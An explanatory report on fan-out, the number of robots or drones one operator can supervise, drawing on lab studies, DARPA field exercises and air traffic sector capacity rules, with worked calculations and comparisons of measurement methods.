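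The first group of 13 people guided robots to goals in mazes, using either junction commands or region-of-interest control, in which the software explored and planned the route itself. A second group of 24 people then each managed a team of three robots until it had collected nine goals. The teams covered every mix of the two control types, and the mazes had three levels of difficulty. Each combination of team and difficulty had 9 to 15 runs.

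Predicted and measured completion times agreed closely in the easiest mazes. In harder mazes, people directing teams in which at least two robots needed junction commands finished much sooner than predicted, because they found a way to reduce their workload. They stationed the robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them, ignoring any robot with no goal nearby.

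This strategy worked because any robot could collect any goal, whereas the model assumed that each robot had a separate job. The errors also occurred where the model predicted that two robots would do as well as three. The model apparently identified when operators would be overloaded, but it did not allow for operators changing how they worked in response.

The predicted ranking of the teams nearly matched the measured one. This helps a designer choosing between forms of control, who may need to know only which is better. It is less useful for deciding how many robots to assign. Because everyone had three robots, the experiment did not measure the largest number a person could manage.

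### Four predictions of the same limit

In a 2007 paper, Crandall and Cummings tested fan-out predictions against a measured peak. Twelve people each completed six eight-minute sessions, covering teams of two, four, six and eight robots. The later study of attention errors with eight robots used the same object-collecting task, so the two papers may share data.

As in the later study, the number of objects collected levelled off at about six robots, and larger teams lost more robots. Crandall and Cummings therefore put the measured fan-out at four to six, and noted that the best size depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. The total understates what the larger teams did, because they collected only about three more objects than teams of two but fetched more of them from deep inside the maze.

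The researchers then took the measurements from each team size in turn and checked whether four published methods could predict this result.

| Method | Predicted fan-out | Compared with the measured four to six |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with team size, reaching about 4 with eight robots | Too low from small teams |
| NT/IT + 1 | Rose with team size, reaching 4 to 6 with six and eight robots | Too low from small teams |
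| NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | Similar for every team size | Too low |
| Curves of performance with and without attention | 3 from teams of two, four and eight; 5 from teams of six | Too low except from teams of six |

A count of active robots cannot exceed the number supplied, so it was bound to underestimate fan-out for small teams. The second method failed because neglect time changed with team size. People with only two robots used their spare time to correct routes that looked odd, which ended the neglect period early. People with larger teams left the robots alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze.

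The same thing could happen with the imaginary drone, which can run alone for 100 seconds. If an operator with only two drones returned to each after 40 seconds to adjust its route, the formula would give 40/20 + 1 = 3. The same operator might leave each one alone for the full 100 seconds when supervising six.

Interaction time hardly changed. It was 2.34 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, although Olsen and Wood had expected it to grow with team size. Crandall and Cummings measure the time spent choosing the next robot separately, so their interaction time may leave out the part most likely to grow.

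Including wait time made the predictions more consistent, because longer waits in larger teams offset the longer neglect times. The predictions were still too low, as one would expect from the queueing model.

Crandall and Cummings concluded that none of the four methods consistently predicted the measured fan-out. They then built a discrete-event simulation from the full range of recorded behaviour instead of the averages. The simulation included how people chose the next robot and how long they took to choose. For each prediction, they averaged 10,000 simulated samples.

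The simulation followed the measured trends in objects collected and robots lost, though it tended to predict slightly worse results than people achieved. It was less accurate when the predicted team was much larger or smaller than the measured one, especially when the measurements came from teams of two. People also picked the right robot less often as the team grew. Crandall and Cummings suggested combining measurements from several team sizes. For the imaginary drone, trials with three and six drones would probably be a better basis for choosing between four and five than trials with one or two.

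### Separating what the robot can do from what the operator expects

A neglect period may end because the robot needs help or because the operator thinks it does. The usual definition of neglect time mixes these cases. Perkins and colleagues (2025) replace it with the time a robot can work by itself and the time the operator estimates it can.

The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, called potential fan-out. An operator's actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the operator's estimate of the robot's ability and its true ability grows. In the study, this model was more accurate than the two older models, which overestimated fan-out.

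A prediction based only on the robot's ability is too high if the operator returns to the robot before it needs attention, as Olsen and Wood found when they measured neglect time without users. An operator who leaves the imaginary drone alone for only 60 of the 100 seconds it can work unattended can manage 60/20 + 1 = 4 drones instead of six.

Too much trust can also make the prediction too high. If the operator leaves each drone for 150 seconds, it stops doing useful work after 100 and then waits for 50. An analyst who treated the full 150 seconds as neglect time would get a fan-out of 8.5, although the drone's ability supports only six. The revised model prevents this error by limiting fan-out to what the robot's ability supports. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the revised model keeps this limit when researchers calibrate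 it for measurement error, while the earlier models have no such limit. In that study, which used a new test task, the revised model was again more accurate than two earlier ones.

The distinction may also explain why the older formulas gave estimates that were too low in Crandall and Cummings's experiment but too high in the 2025 studies. Crandall and Cummings ended the neglect period whenever the operator chose to return, so an operator with time to spare made the robots appear less capable than they were. The estimate can be too high if the analyst bases it on the robot's full ability but the operator does not trust the robot enough to use that ability.

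*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulations for measuring the two times separately. The group probably used these simulations for its 2025 experiments. The player directs a team of robots that must find keys and deliver them to locks before time runs out. In the first simulation, the player estimates how long each robot will work alone, and the computer calculates the true time from the robot's speed and the distance it has to travel.

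In the second version, robots have to find their way around walls and other traffic. If the player interrupts a robot, the computer adds the time the robot has already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path. A robot interrupted after 30 seconds with 20 seconds of its path left therefore has a self-sufficient time of 50 seconds. This is an estimate, because traffic might have forced the robot to take another route.

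The first simulation shows players projected movements and countdown timers based on their own estimates, instead of a continuous view of all the robots. This makes measurement easier because it is clear which robot has the player's attention, but it also prevents players from spotting trouble early, whereas users in Olsen and Wood's mazes did so. An operator with live video may return to a vehicle for reasons that the simulation does not capture.

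In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) reports that the new model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older ones across three experiments. The dissertation also extends the model to group commands, which let one person direct more robots but made individual robots harder to observe and direct.

This work gives good reason to measure operators' expectations, because correcting them may raise the number of vehicles one person can supervise without changing the vehicles. If the operator trusts the imaginary drone to run alone for 60 seconds when it can run for 100, a better onboard planner will not help until the operator learns to rely on it. The evidence for the model's accuracy is limited, since it appears to come from one research group's own simulations.

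### Judging a claimed number

The experiments show what a reader needs to know before relying on a claim about how many vehicles one person can control. The table shows how six questions apply to two of the measured figures.

| Question | Olsen and Wood: 9.09 | Crandall and Cummings: 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Find ten targets in a maze with few obstacles | Bring objects out of a maze within eight minutes |
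| What counted as acceptable performance? | A robot was moving | The team's results peaked or levelled off |
| What motivated the operators? | Prizes for the first three in each race | Hourly pay and a $100 gift certificate for the best score |
| How much training did they have? | About 30 minutes per type of robot in the early trials | Training on all functions and a full practice session |
| What could go wrong with the vehicles? | They stopped at obstacles but never crashed | They could be lost at the deadline but always knew their position |
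| Did the number include idle vehicles? | No, it was the average number moving out of 18 | Yes, it was the size of the team |

Olsen and Wood's higher figure is not evidence of a better interface, because their task was different and they counted only moving robots, whereas Crandall and Cummings counted the whole team. Other studies are often just as hard to compare, because most researchers build their own simulation. Perkins and colleagues listed 17 simulations from earlier work and found that only five included a measure of how many vehicles one person could handle.

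Motivation can raise or lower the result. People competing for prizes may work harder than anyone could sustain through a long shift, while bored volunteers may make a good system look poor. Crandall and colleagues recommend measuring people with the same skills as the eventual operators. Students who have just learned the controls usually lack those skills.

Simulated vehicles also tend to have fewer faults and more reliable warnings than real ones. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that fan-out does not account for false alarms. If each imaginary drone raised one false alarm per round and the operator needed 5 seconds to dismiss it, fan-out would fall from six to five.

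A reader should also check whether anyone controlled the stated number of vehicles. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of remote search and rescue, gives a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. These figures appear alongside the share of the operator's time that a robot took up, and seem to be calculated from it. If so, one robot took about 43 percent of a person's time with planning and 60 percent without. The figures suggest that a person might manage two robots that could plan but only one that could not, though a trial with two robots would still have to confirm this.

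## Revising the number as vehicles become more autonomous

A tested fleet size holds only for the vehicle that people tested. If better software let the imaginary drone run unattended for 200 seconds instead of 100, and each interaction still took 20 seconds, fan-out would rise from 6 to 11:

FO = 200/20 + 1 = 11

In the finite-source queue model, too, one operator could supervise more drones. If the operator is to be busy at most 70 percent of the time, the limit would rise from four of the original drones to eight of the improved ones. The average wait per call would grow from 13 to 22 seconds, but each drone would call about half as often, so it would spend a slightly smaller share of its time waiting.

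### Why the gain is often smaller

This calculation assumes that the remaining calls are no harder than those eliminated, but software usually takes over the easy calls first. Suppose half of the original drone's calls were simple, such as approving a detour around a mast, and took 10 seconds, while the other half were difficult and took 30. If the new software handles all the simple calls, the drone runs for 200 seconds between calls, but the average interaction takes 30 seconds.

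The operator also returns to each drone after a longer absence and may have played no part in what it did in the meantime. Working out where the drone is and why it changed its route could add another 10 seconds. An operator who does not trust the new software may check the drone after 150 seconds, although it could have run unattended for 200.

| Change, added to those above it | Neglect time (s) | Interaction time (s) | Fan-out |
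|---|---|---|---|
| Original drone | 100 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Half as many calls | 200 | 20 | 11.0 |
| Only difficult calls remain | 200 | 30 | 7.7 |
| Operator must rebuild awareness | 200 | 40 | 6.0 |
| Operator returns early | 150 | 40 | 4.8 |

In this example, the two increases in interaction time cancel the whole benefit of the longer neglect time. Fan-out rises only if neglect time grows proportionally more than interaction time. The last row is probably too pessimistic, since a check that finds nothing wrong should take less than 40 seconds. Training could also reverse the loss in that row, because the drone's own ability has not changed. The revised fan-out model of 2025 therefore separates this kind of loss from the drone's ability.

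The new software may be worth having even if the number of drones stays at six. Each drone works longer between stops, and the operator no longer spends time on trivial decisions. But a force that cut its staff in proportion to the longer neglect time would overload the remaining operators.

### Early comparisons of automation and fleet size

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed simulator studies in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* to see which parts of the operator's job software had taken over. They divided aircraft control into three nested loops. The innermost, motion control, keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop, navigation, takes it along a route and around threats, and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too.

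The table gives the review's figure for the largest number of vehicles that one operator controlled effectively in each study. Software handled motion control in every study.

| Vehicles | Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft, basic controls | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small aircraft with autopilot | Software, with approval | Operator | 2 |
| Small aircraft with automatic alerts | Operator | Software, with approval | 2 |
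| Aircraft in tests by Ruff and colleagues | Software, with approval or veto | Software, with approval | 4 |
| Combat aircraft that proposed plans | Software, with approval | Software, with approval | 4 |
| Aircraft attacking air defences | Software, with approval | Software offered options or sought approval | 5 |
| Search munitions | Software alone | Software, with approval or veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Software alone | Software, with approval | 12 |
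| Crewed aircraft under air traffic control | Software, with veto | Not applicable | 11 |

The number rises as software takes over navigation, but the table cannot show how much of the rise is due to automation, because the missions also differed. A missile or search munition flies fast and in one direction, leaving little time or fuel for an operator to intervene, so it would demand less attention than a returning aircraft even with the same software. The team also judged the levels of automation afterwards, from studies designed to answer other questions. In most of these studies, an expert observer decided what counted as acceptable performance.

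Some of the numbers also reflect limits the experimenters chose. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) and a 2004 follow-up study had people control up to four aircraft, so the four in the table may not be the most a person could control.

Those two studies are more useful for comparing kinds of automation. As Cummings, Bruni and colleagues summarise them, people performed best, trusted the system most and gave the highest ratings of situation awareness when the software needed their approval before acting. They did worse under management by exception, in which they could only veto its actions. When the software was less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft grew.

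However, requiring approval takes more of the operator's time as the fleet grows. If each aircraft proposes a new plan once a minute and the operator needs 5 seconds to check it, four aircraft would take up a third of the operator's time, and twelve would take up all of it. A designer who wants a much larger fleet therefore has to let the software take some actions without approval, although people may have performed better with four aircraft when approval was required.

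Operators can also begin to approve the software's proposals with little scrutiny. In tests by Dunlap (2006) with four, six and eight combat aircraft, operators grew used to accepting the proposals, which were usually right. At higher levels of automation, they destroyed more objects that were not targets. The final design limited each operator to four aircraft. Because the approvals were quick, timing them alone would have suggested that each operator could supervise more.

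These results are old and come only from simulations. Since then, software that plans routes for many vehicles, divides tasks among them and recovers from common faults has made it possible to test much larger fleets outdoors.

### One commander and a swarm in a mock town

The largest such tests took place in DARPA's OFFSET programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of one team's commanders during the final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The swarm combined small wheeled robots with several models of quadcopter, most of them costing about $750 to $3,900. Some missions also included simulated vehicles, which the commander directed in the same way as the real ones.

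The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and worked from a three-dimensional model of the town, with no direct view of the vehicles. Before a mission, the team prepared a plan, and the commander could start each phase with a single action. The commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. Naming particular vehicles gave the commander more control but took longer.

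In a shift on 16 November, the team had 91 physical vehicles ready, and the commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The counts of 74 and 103 include every vehicle used over a period, so they are larger than the number working at any one moment. The quadcopters' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and devices standing in for enemies and bombs disabled many vehicles soon after launch.

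The team had the most vehicles available on the afternoon shift of 18 November, with 140 physical and 50 simulated. It sent out 110 of them under two commanders, each responsible for one side of the team's area. The shift therefore does not show what one person can do with 190 vehicles.

### How often the commander was overloaded

Adams and her co-authors estimated workload every five seconds from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Neural networks turned these readings into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, about 3 percent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level, and none were low enough to count as underload.

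Workload varied a good deal around the average. While the visitors watched on 16 November, the commander was overloaded in 16 percent of the estimates, compared with 5 percent during the rest of the shift. The commander would normally have waited for vehicles blocked by others near the launch area to get clear on their own, but intervened early that day to get the swarm moving. The software's neglect time had not changed, but the commander used less of it because an audience was watching.

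The measurements could be too low or too high. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which they expected to be a major part of the total. They instead used an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Stress also raises heart and breathing rates, which probably made the physical part of the workload look higher than it was. The commander's own ratings during the visit were lower than the sensors' estimates. The 3 percent figure is best read as a sign that overload came in short bursts, since small errors around the threshold could change it considerably.

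Both commanders had also helped develop the system and worked on the project since 2017. They usually spent three to eight hours a week using the interface. A newly trained soldier might take longer with each order and find it harder to tell a serious fault from one the vehicles would resolve themselves.

### What the commander did not control

The vehicles planned their own routes, avoided obstacles and chose safe altitudes. Aircraft returned to the launch area by themselves when they finished a task or an enemy device disabled them. An aircraft with a low battery could hand its task to another. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024) quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and adjusts it slightly.

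People other than the commander set out the vehicles, changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed orders to the swarm. A colleague told the commander which plan or tactics to use, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. Doing these jobs as well would have lengthened the commander's interaction time and increased the workload.

The second OFFSET team, whose single operator commanded 174 vehicles, settled on its five human roles by trial and error over several exercises. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that each role carried as much responsibility as the team found one person could handle without overload. The ratio of 174 to one therefore partly reflects how the team divided the human work.

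The advantage of automatic allocation disappeared when a commander could not rely on it. In one of the first shifts to mix real and simulated vehicles, the software assigned tasks to both without distinguishing between them. One commander had to pick simulated quadcopters out of the launch area one by one, because an order to a real one could endanger the safety crew. He described himself as "red lined" when he had to keep giving such explicit orders. During that time, his effort grew with the number of vehicles he had to choose, much as if the software could not assign groups.

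### One supervisor underground

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots into tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves to find objects and report their positions. The rules allowed only one human supervisor to interact with a team's robots. Teams could not add a second operator to share the work, so they had to decide how much to leave to the robots.

*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes how Team MARBLE left most of the searching to its robots. Each robot chose where to explore next, planned a path and shared its map with any robot or radio beacon in range. The supervisor could stop a robot, send it to a chosen point, call it home or tell it to drop a beacon. Other teams relied more on a supervisor to coordinate their robots' movements.

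Radio contact underground was poor, so a robot might need help when nobody could give it. If a robot goes out of range for ten minutes and gets stuck after three, it waits at least seven minutes even if the supervisor is free. More staff or a better display would not shorten that wait. The robot needs either a longer neglect time or a way to restore contact, which is one reason MARBLE's robots carried beacons.

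Software merged the robots' reports of similar objects in nearby places, but the supervisor still had to look at the images, correct the type or position if necessary and submit the result. This work depends more on the number of reports than on the number of robots. If each report takes 30 seconds to check, four robots that each send ten reports an hour would take up 20 minutes of the supervisor's hour, while eight robots that each send two would take up eight minutes.

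OFFSET and the underground challenge both show one person directing robots that can do most of their work alone, but they do not give comparable fan-out figures. The OFFSET commanders could lose many vehicles and still complete a mission, and they had a large support crew. The underground supervisor had less help during a run but needed correct reports more than continuous control of every robot.

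### When the fleet changes size

The number of vehicles an operator supervises may change during a mission as some are lost and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested whether a change in fleet size affects workload in its own right. In two online studies, a total of 34 people watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

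The first study used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by two at most. Compared with when the number had not changed, people tended to report the same or higher workload after a small decrease, and the same or lower workload after a small increase. This is the opposite of what would happen if they were just rating each clip as easier or harder than the last. The researchers suggest that effort from a larger swarm carries over for a time, and that people can ease into a slightly larger swarm.

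The second study used 8 to 24 drones and larger changes. When the number changed by eight or more, the carry-over in workload faded, but people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues interpret the fading as a mental reset and suggest that designers might add vehicles gradually or use a large change to clear the effects of earlier overload.

That advice goes further than the evidence. The differences were modest, the clips were very short, and participants had no vehicles to control. The researchers also point out that software could do most of this monitoring. The study does give a reason to be careful with a common remedy for overload, handing a few vehicles to someone else. An operator who hands over two of 20 drones may not feel the benefit at once, so a planner should make the transfer before the operator is in difficulty.

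### Vehicles assigned and vehicles attended to

As neglect time grows, the number of vehicles assigned to an operator becomes a poorer measure of what the operator is doing. If a much more capable drone ran for four hours between problems and then needed two minutes of help, an operator responsible for 40 of them would be busy about 33 percent of the time. The staffing ratio would be 40 to one, but the average number of drones receiving help at any moment would be about 0.33.

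A ratio of driverless taxis or delivery drones to remote assistants can describe different quantities. It might be the number of in-service vehicles assigned to each assistant on duty, or the number an assistant can help or watch at one time. A company could truthfully give 40 for the first and one for the second. Dividing the whole fleet by the whole staff would give a third number, because some vehicles are parked and some assistants are off duty.

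Adams told Oregon State University that using delivery drones on a large scale would require one person to be responsible for very large numbers of them. This describes how many drones a person would be assigned, not whether the arrangement is safe. Its safety depends on how often the drones need help, how long the help takes and what the drones do while they wait.

The vehicle counts reported for OFFSET are easy to confuse. According to the university's summary, up to 250 vehicles were deployed at once during the project. For the largest shift of the final exercise, however, Adams and her co-authors report that their team had 190 vehicles available and sent out 110, with two people in command.

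### When simultaneous failures set the limit

The operator with 40 capable drones seems to have plenty of spare time. If the drones fail independently, the queueing model gives an average wait of just under a minute, and four or more drones need attention at once only about 1 percent of the time. Based on ordinary demand, the fleet could be much larger.

A storm or a network fault can make several drones fail at once. Suppose 10 percent of the drones call for help together, giving the operator four calls of two minutes each. The second drone waits two minutes, the third four and the last six. If this happens once a month, it adds only eight minutes to the month's work, so the operator's average busy time hardly changes.

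If a share p of N vehicles calls at once, the last one waits:

Longest wait = (p × N − 1) × IT

If no vehicle may wait longer than T, the largest fleet is therefore:

N = (T/IT + 1) / p

With a maximum wait of two minutes, the limit is (2/2 + 1)/0.1 = 20 drones. The other methods allow far more:

| Method | Largest fleet |
|---|---|
| NT/IT + 1 | 121 |
| Busy time below 70% | More than 80 |
| No wait above two minutes when 10% call at once | 20 |

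The formula for simultaneous calls does not include neglect time. If better software doubled neglect time to eight hours, fan-out would rise to 241, but the operator could still handle only 20 drones in the emergency. Improved vehicles need less routine attention, but they raise the limit set by a shared failure only if they also make such failures smaller or easier to deal with.

The OFFSET exercise gives some evidence that these events happen in practice. The commanders' longest spell of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came on 17 November, when the team was struggling with its communications network and had switched to only 30 simulated vehicles. That was a small number compared with other shifts, but one fault affected them all, and the commander was trying to issue orders through a system that kept failing.

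Later in the same shift, quadcopters of one model began to fall from the sky in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour. The display was not showing the vehicles' positions. When the data returned, the commander tried to order every aircraft of that model back to the launch area, while colleagues pressed for the orders to go out. The team thought the wind was the most likely cause. A uniform fleet is easier to operate on a normal day, but its vehicles share the same weaknesses, so failures can spread through it.

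Designers can raise the limit by changing any of the three quantities in the formula. If the capable drones could land or circle safely for ten minutes, the maximum fleet would rise from 20 to 60. If each interaction took one minute instead of two, the maximum would rise to 30. Using several designs, or installing a software update on a few vehicles at a time, might reduce the share that fails together from 10 to 5 percent, which would raise the maximum to 40. A group command can also shorten the response when every affected vehicle needs the same order, provided the command link still works.

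Sharing work between operators helps with only some failures. Suppose five people each supervise 40 drones. If a local storm affects four drones in one person's area, no drone has to wait as long as four of the five operators are free. If a network fault affects 10 percent of every fleet, 20 drones need help at once, and each operator still has four to handle. A planner who counts on operators helping each other has to consider whether the same event would keep them all busy.

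## Setting a working limit: the example of air traffic sectors

A limit on fleet size has little effect unless someone checks it in time and knows what to do when the fleet is about to exceed it. Air traffic authorities have dealt with this problem for decades. They divide airspace into sectors, each with its own controller or small team, and set a number of aircraft for each sector at which staff must consider acting.

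When an aircraft approaches a sector, the controllers accept it from the previous sector, make radio contact and read its flight plan. While it crosses, they follow it on a screen and tell it when to climb, descend or turn. They change its course if it might pass too close to another aircraft. At the end of the crossing, they hand it over to the next sector.

Controllers' workload limits the number of aircraft in a sector more than space does. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, estimate that separation distances alone would allow about one aircraft per 30 cubic nautical miles. The high-altitude airspace they studied held one aircraft per 2,700 cubic nautical miles at its busiest moment.

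### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

From 1995 to 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) based each sector's number, called the monitor alert parameter, on how long aircraft took to cross the sector. The FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity* explains the reasoning. The agency assumed that a sector worked best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes, which allows 900/25 = 36 seconds of a controller's time for each one. If T is the average crossing time in minutes, then:

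Sector limit = 60 × T/36 = 5T/3

A sector that takes 9 minutes to cross therefore has a limit of 15 aircraft. The table in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) gives the same value and caps the limit at 18 for crossings of 11 minutes or more.

The rule closely resembles fan-out. Each aircraft needs 36 seconds of attention during its 540 seconds in the sector, which leaves 504 seconds for the others:

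FO = 504/36 + 1 = 15

Taken literally, the rule implies that 15 aircraft would keep the controller busy all the time, but the 36 seconds may include some pauses. They do if 25 aircraft in 15 minutes was a comfortable load. But Vern Payne, speaking for the FAA in a question session recorded in *Airspace Capacity* (2025), from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, said the figure came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches. If they timed only active work, the rule left controllers no spare time.

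The rule also assumed that an aircraft needs the same 36 seconds in every sector. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP)* (2016), compared the formula with the limits in use around Miami. In one sector, where crossing times varied widely, the formula gave 18 aircraft but local staff had set the limit at 10. In another, where crossing times varied little, it gave about 11 and staff had set 15. Hanson and his co-authors inferred that staff had corrected the formula from experience, but did not know the staff's reasons. Choosing a different week in the same season also changed the formula's result by 1.9 aircraft on average.

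The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) replaced the crossing-time rule with a workload model because the old rule did not account for differences in complexity between sectors. The new model adds up the time controllers need for tasks such as accepting aircraft, scanning the screen and keeping aircraft apart. It limits the total to 90 percent of the available time, or 810 seconds in every 15 minutes. Payne still recommended the old rule as a starting point for control centres that have never analysed their capacity.

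### Why conflict work grows faster than traffic

Welch and his co-authors divided a controller's work into four kinds. One is resolving conflicts, which occur when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Background work, such as checking weather forecasts, does not depend on traffic. Transition work is the routine task of taking over each aircraft as it enters the sector and passing it on. Recurring work, such as scanning and updating flight plans, continues for as long as an aircraft is in the sector.

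Transition and recurring work double when traffic doubles. Conflict work roughly quadruples, because it depends on the number of pairs. Eight aircraft form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120. The model estimates conflicts by picturing a box around each aircraft that no other should enter. The faster the aircraft approach one another, the more airspace each box sweeps through in an hour. If N is the average number of aircraft and Q the volume of the sector, then:

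Conflicts per hour = 2 × H × V × S × N(N + 1)/Q

H and V are the horizontal and vertical distances that aircraft must keep from each other, and S is their average closing speed. The formula has N + 1 instead of a second N because the number of aircraft varies randomly around its average.

The table applies the model to the paper's example, a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles that takes 20 minutes to cross. The distances are 7 nautical miles and 1,000 feet, and the closing speed is 440 knots.

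| Work | Time needed | 8 aircraft | 12 aircraft | 16 aircraft | 20 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Fixed share | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Transition | 15 s per crossing | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Recurring | 2 s per aircraft every 5 minutes | 5% | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| Conflict | 50 s per conflict | 10% | 22% | 38% | 59% |
| Total busy time | | 35% | 55% | 79% | 107% |

Welch and colleagues took 80 percent as the highest workload a controller could accept, a figure from Schmidt's simulations, so this sector is full at 16 aircraft. With eight aircraft, the work that depends on traffic takes up 25 percent of the controller's time. If this work doubled with 16 aircraft, the total would be only about 60 percent, including the fixed 10 percent for background work.

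The researchers compared the model's limits with the highest five-minute average count in each of 455 sectors, mostly in the northeastern United States, over three clear weekdays. The count exceeded the calculated limit in only ten sectors, and in only two of those by more than two aircraft. This supports the model less than it seems to, because most sectors never received as many aircraft as they could handle, so their counts would also have stayed below limits that were too high. The researchers had also adjusted some of the task times to fit these counts.

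Welch (2015), in *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, fitted a later version of the model to 8,922 daily peak counts from the whole continental United States. In this version, recurring work took about five times as long as either conflict or transition work in the average sector at capacity, and conflict work dominated only in very small sectors. A designer relying on the 2007 version would have automated conflict resolution, while one relying on the 2015 version would focus on help with monitoring and spacing. Both versions give plausible totals, so a model that predicts a sensible limit may still be wrong about what keeps people busy.

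### Eurocontrol's 42 minutes in the hour

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, uses simulation to find a sector's capacity. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* describes how software runs a day's flights through the airspace. Each event triggers tasks of a set length. For example, if an aircraft has to descend, the simulated controller gives the clearance and later checks the aircraft's altitude. Analysts then plot the controller's working time against the number of aircraft that enter the sector per hour.

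The sector is at capacity when working time reaches 42 minutes in the hour, or 70 percent. Analysts settled on this threshold by adjusting the task logic in the earliest studies and running real-time simulations alongside them, and Eurocontrol still used it in 2025. The other 18 minutes are for recovery and for work that no single event triggers, such as generally monitoring the radar screen. At least two working controllers from each unit help check the simulated routes and tasks.

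The FAA counts scanning as a task, while Eurocontrol leaves general monitoring in the uncounted 30 percent, so the American ceiling of 90 percent does not necessarily mean a heavier workload. Payne gave a different reason, which was that American automation relieves controllers of much of the work other than keeping aircraft apart.

Brazil allows up to 60 percent and counts radio calls. In an example from the FAA's presentation, aircraft take 12 minutes to cross a sector and each needs six calls of nine seconds:

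Sector limit = 0.6 × 720/(6 × 9) = 8

The old American rule would have allowed 18 aircraft in a sector with the same crossing time. The Brazilian formula amounts to multiplying fan-out by a ceiling on busy time. With a ceiling of 70 percent, the same calculation limits one operator to four of the imaginary drones.

### What staff do when traffic exceeds the limit

The American limit triggers action, but traffic may exceed it. Software forecasts the number of aircraft in each sector and shows a yellow alert if the forecast is near the limit and a red alert if it is above. The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* tells traffic managers to look at least an hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours. When a red alert appears, they must tell the controllers' area what to expect and what they recommend.

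According to Hanson and colleagues, staff usually accept a short overload, split the sector or add a controller. If these measures are not enough, they restrict the flow by spacing aircraft farther apart, rerouting them, holding them in the air or delaying them on the ground. The 2014 order reserved such restrictions mainly for periods when traffic would stay at or above the limit for more than about five minutes.

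Splitting a sector gives each team fewer aircraft and fewer possible conflicts. In the model's example, 20 aircraft would take up 107 percent of one team's time. If managers divided the sector into an upper and a lower half with ten aircraft each, each team would be busy 60 percent of the time. If they instead cut it across the route, every aircraft would pass through both halves, and the extra handovers would raise the figure to 73 percent. In January 2025, the FAA vertically split a sector over the Gulf that was routinely over capacity. The old sector had a limit of 21 aircraft, and the two new ones have limits of 20 and 21.

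Splitting a sector also requires a second team and takes some of the first team's time, because the controller has to brief a colleague, move some aircraft to a new radio frequency and hand them over. Payne said the FAA therefore staffs for normal peak traffic, with a reserve for breaks and training, and opens or combines sectors as demand changes.

Staff must also log each red alert with their analysis, the action they took and the staffing at the time, and keep the log for 45 days. If alerts recur in a sector at the same time every day, staff must look for a lasting remedy, such as redesigning the sector. If they cannot carry it out themselves, they pass the problem to a regional office, which has 60 days to send a draft action plan to the national command centre.

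### An equivalent for uncrewed vehicles

A rule for uncrewed vehicles would need a similar procedure as well as a number. Suppose a unit has a working limit of four imaginary drones per operator, and its launch schedule gives one operator six from 14:00 to 14:20. A supervisor who sees this an hour ahead can delay two launches or assign a second operator. If the search area is quiet and late attention would do little harm, the supervisor might accept the overload and record the reason. If the overload happens every afternoon, the unit should change its schedule or staffing. Without a forecast, the operator may discover the problem only when several drones are already waiting and there is no time to brief a colleague.

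The limit should also change with conditions. American traffic managers may lower a sector's number during storms or equipment failures, although Hanson and his co-authors heard that the alert system often did not reflect such changes. If radio interference added five seconds to each interaction, an operator with four of the imaginary drones would almost reach a 70 percent ceiling, so the supervisor might lower the limit to three.

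### Where the analogy fails

If a controller is late with an instruction, the pilots of crewed aircraft keep flying, manage their own fuel and engines, and can respond to a collision warning. A drone's operator may have to do the controller's job and part of the pilot's as well. Software can do some of the pilot's work by making the drone circle or return home, but only while the battery lasts. The quadcopters in the OFFSET exercise could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes.

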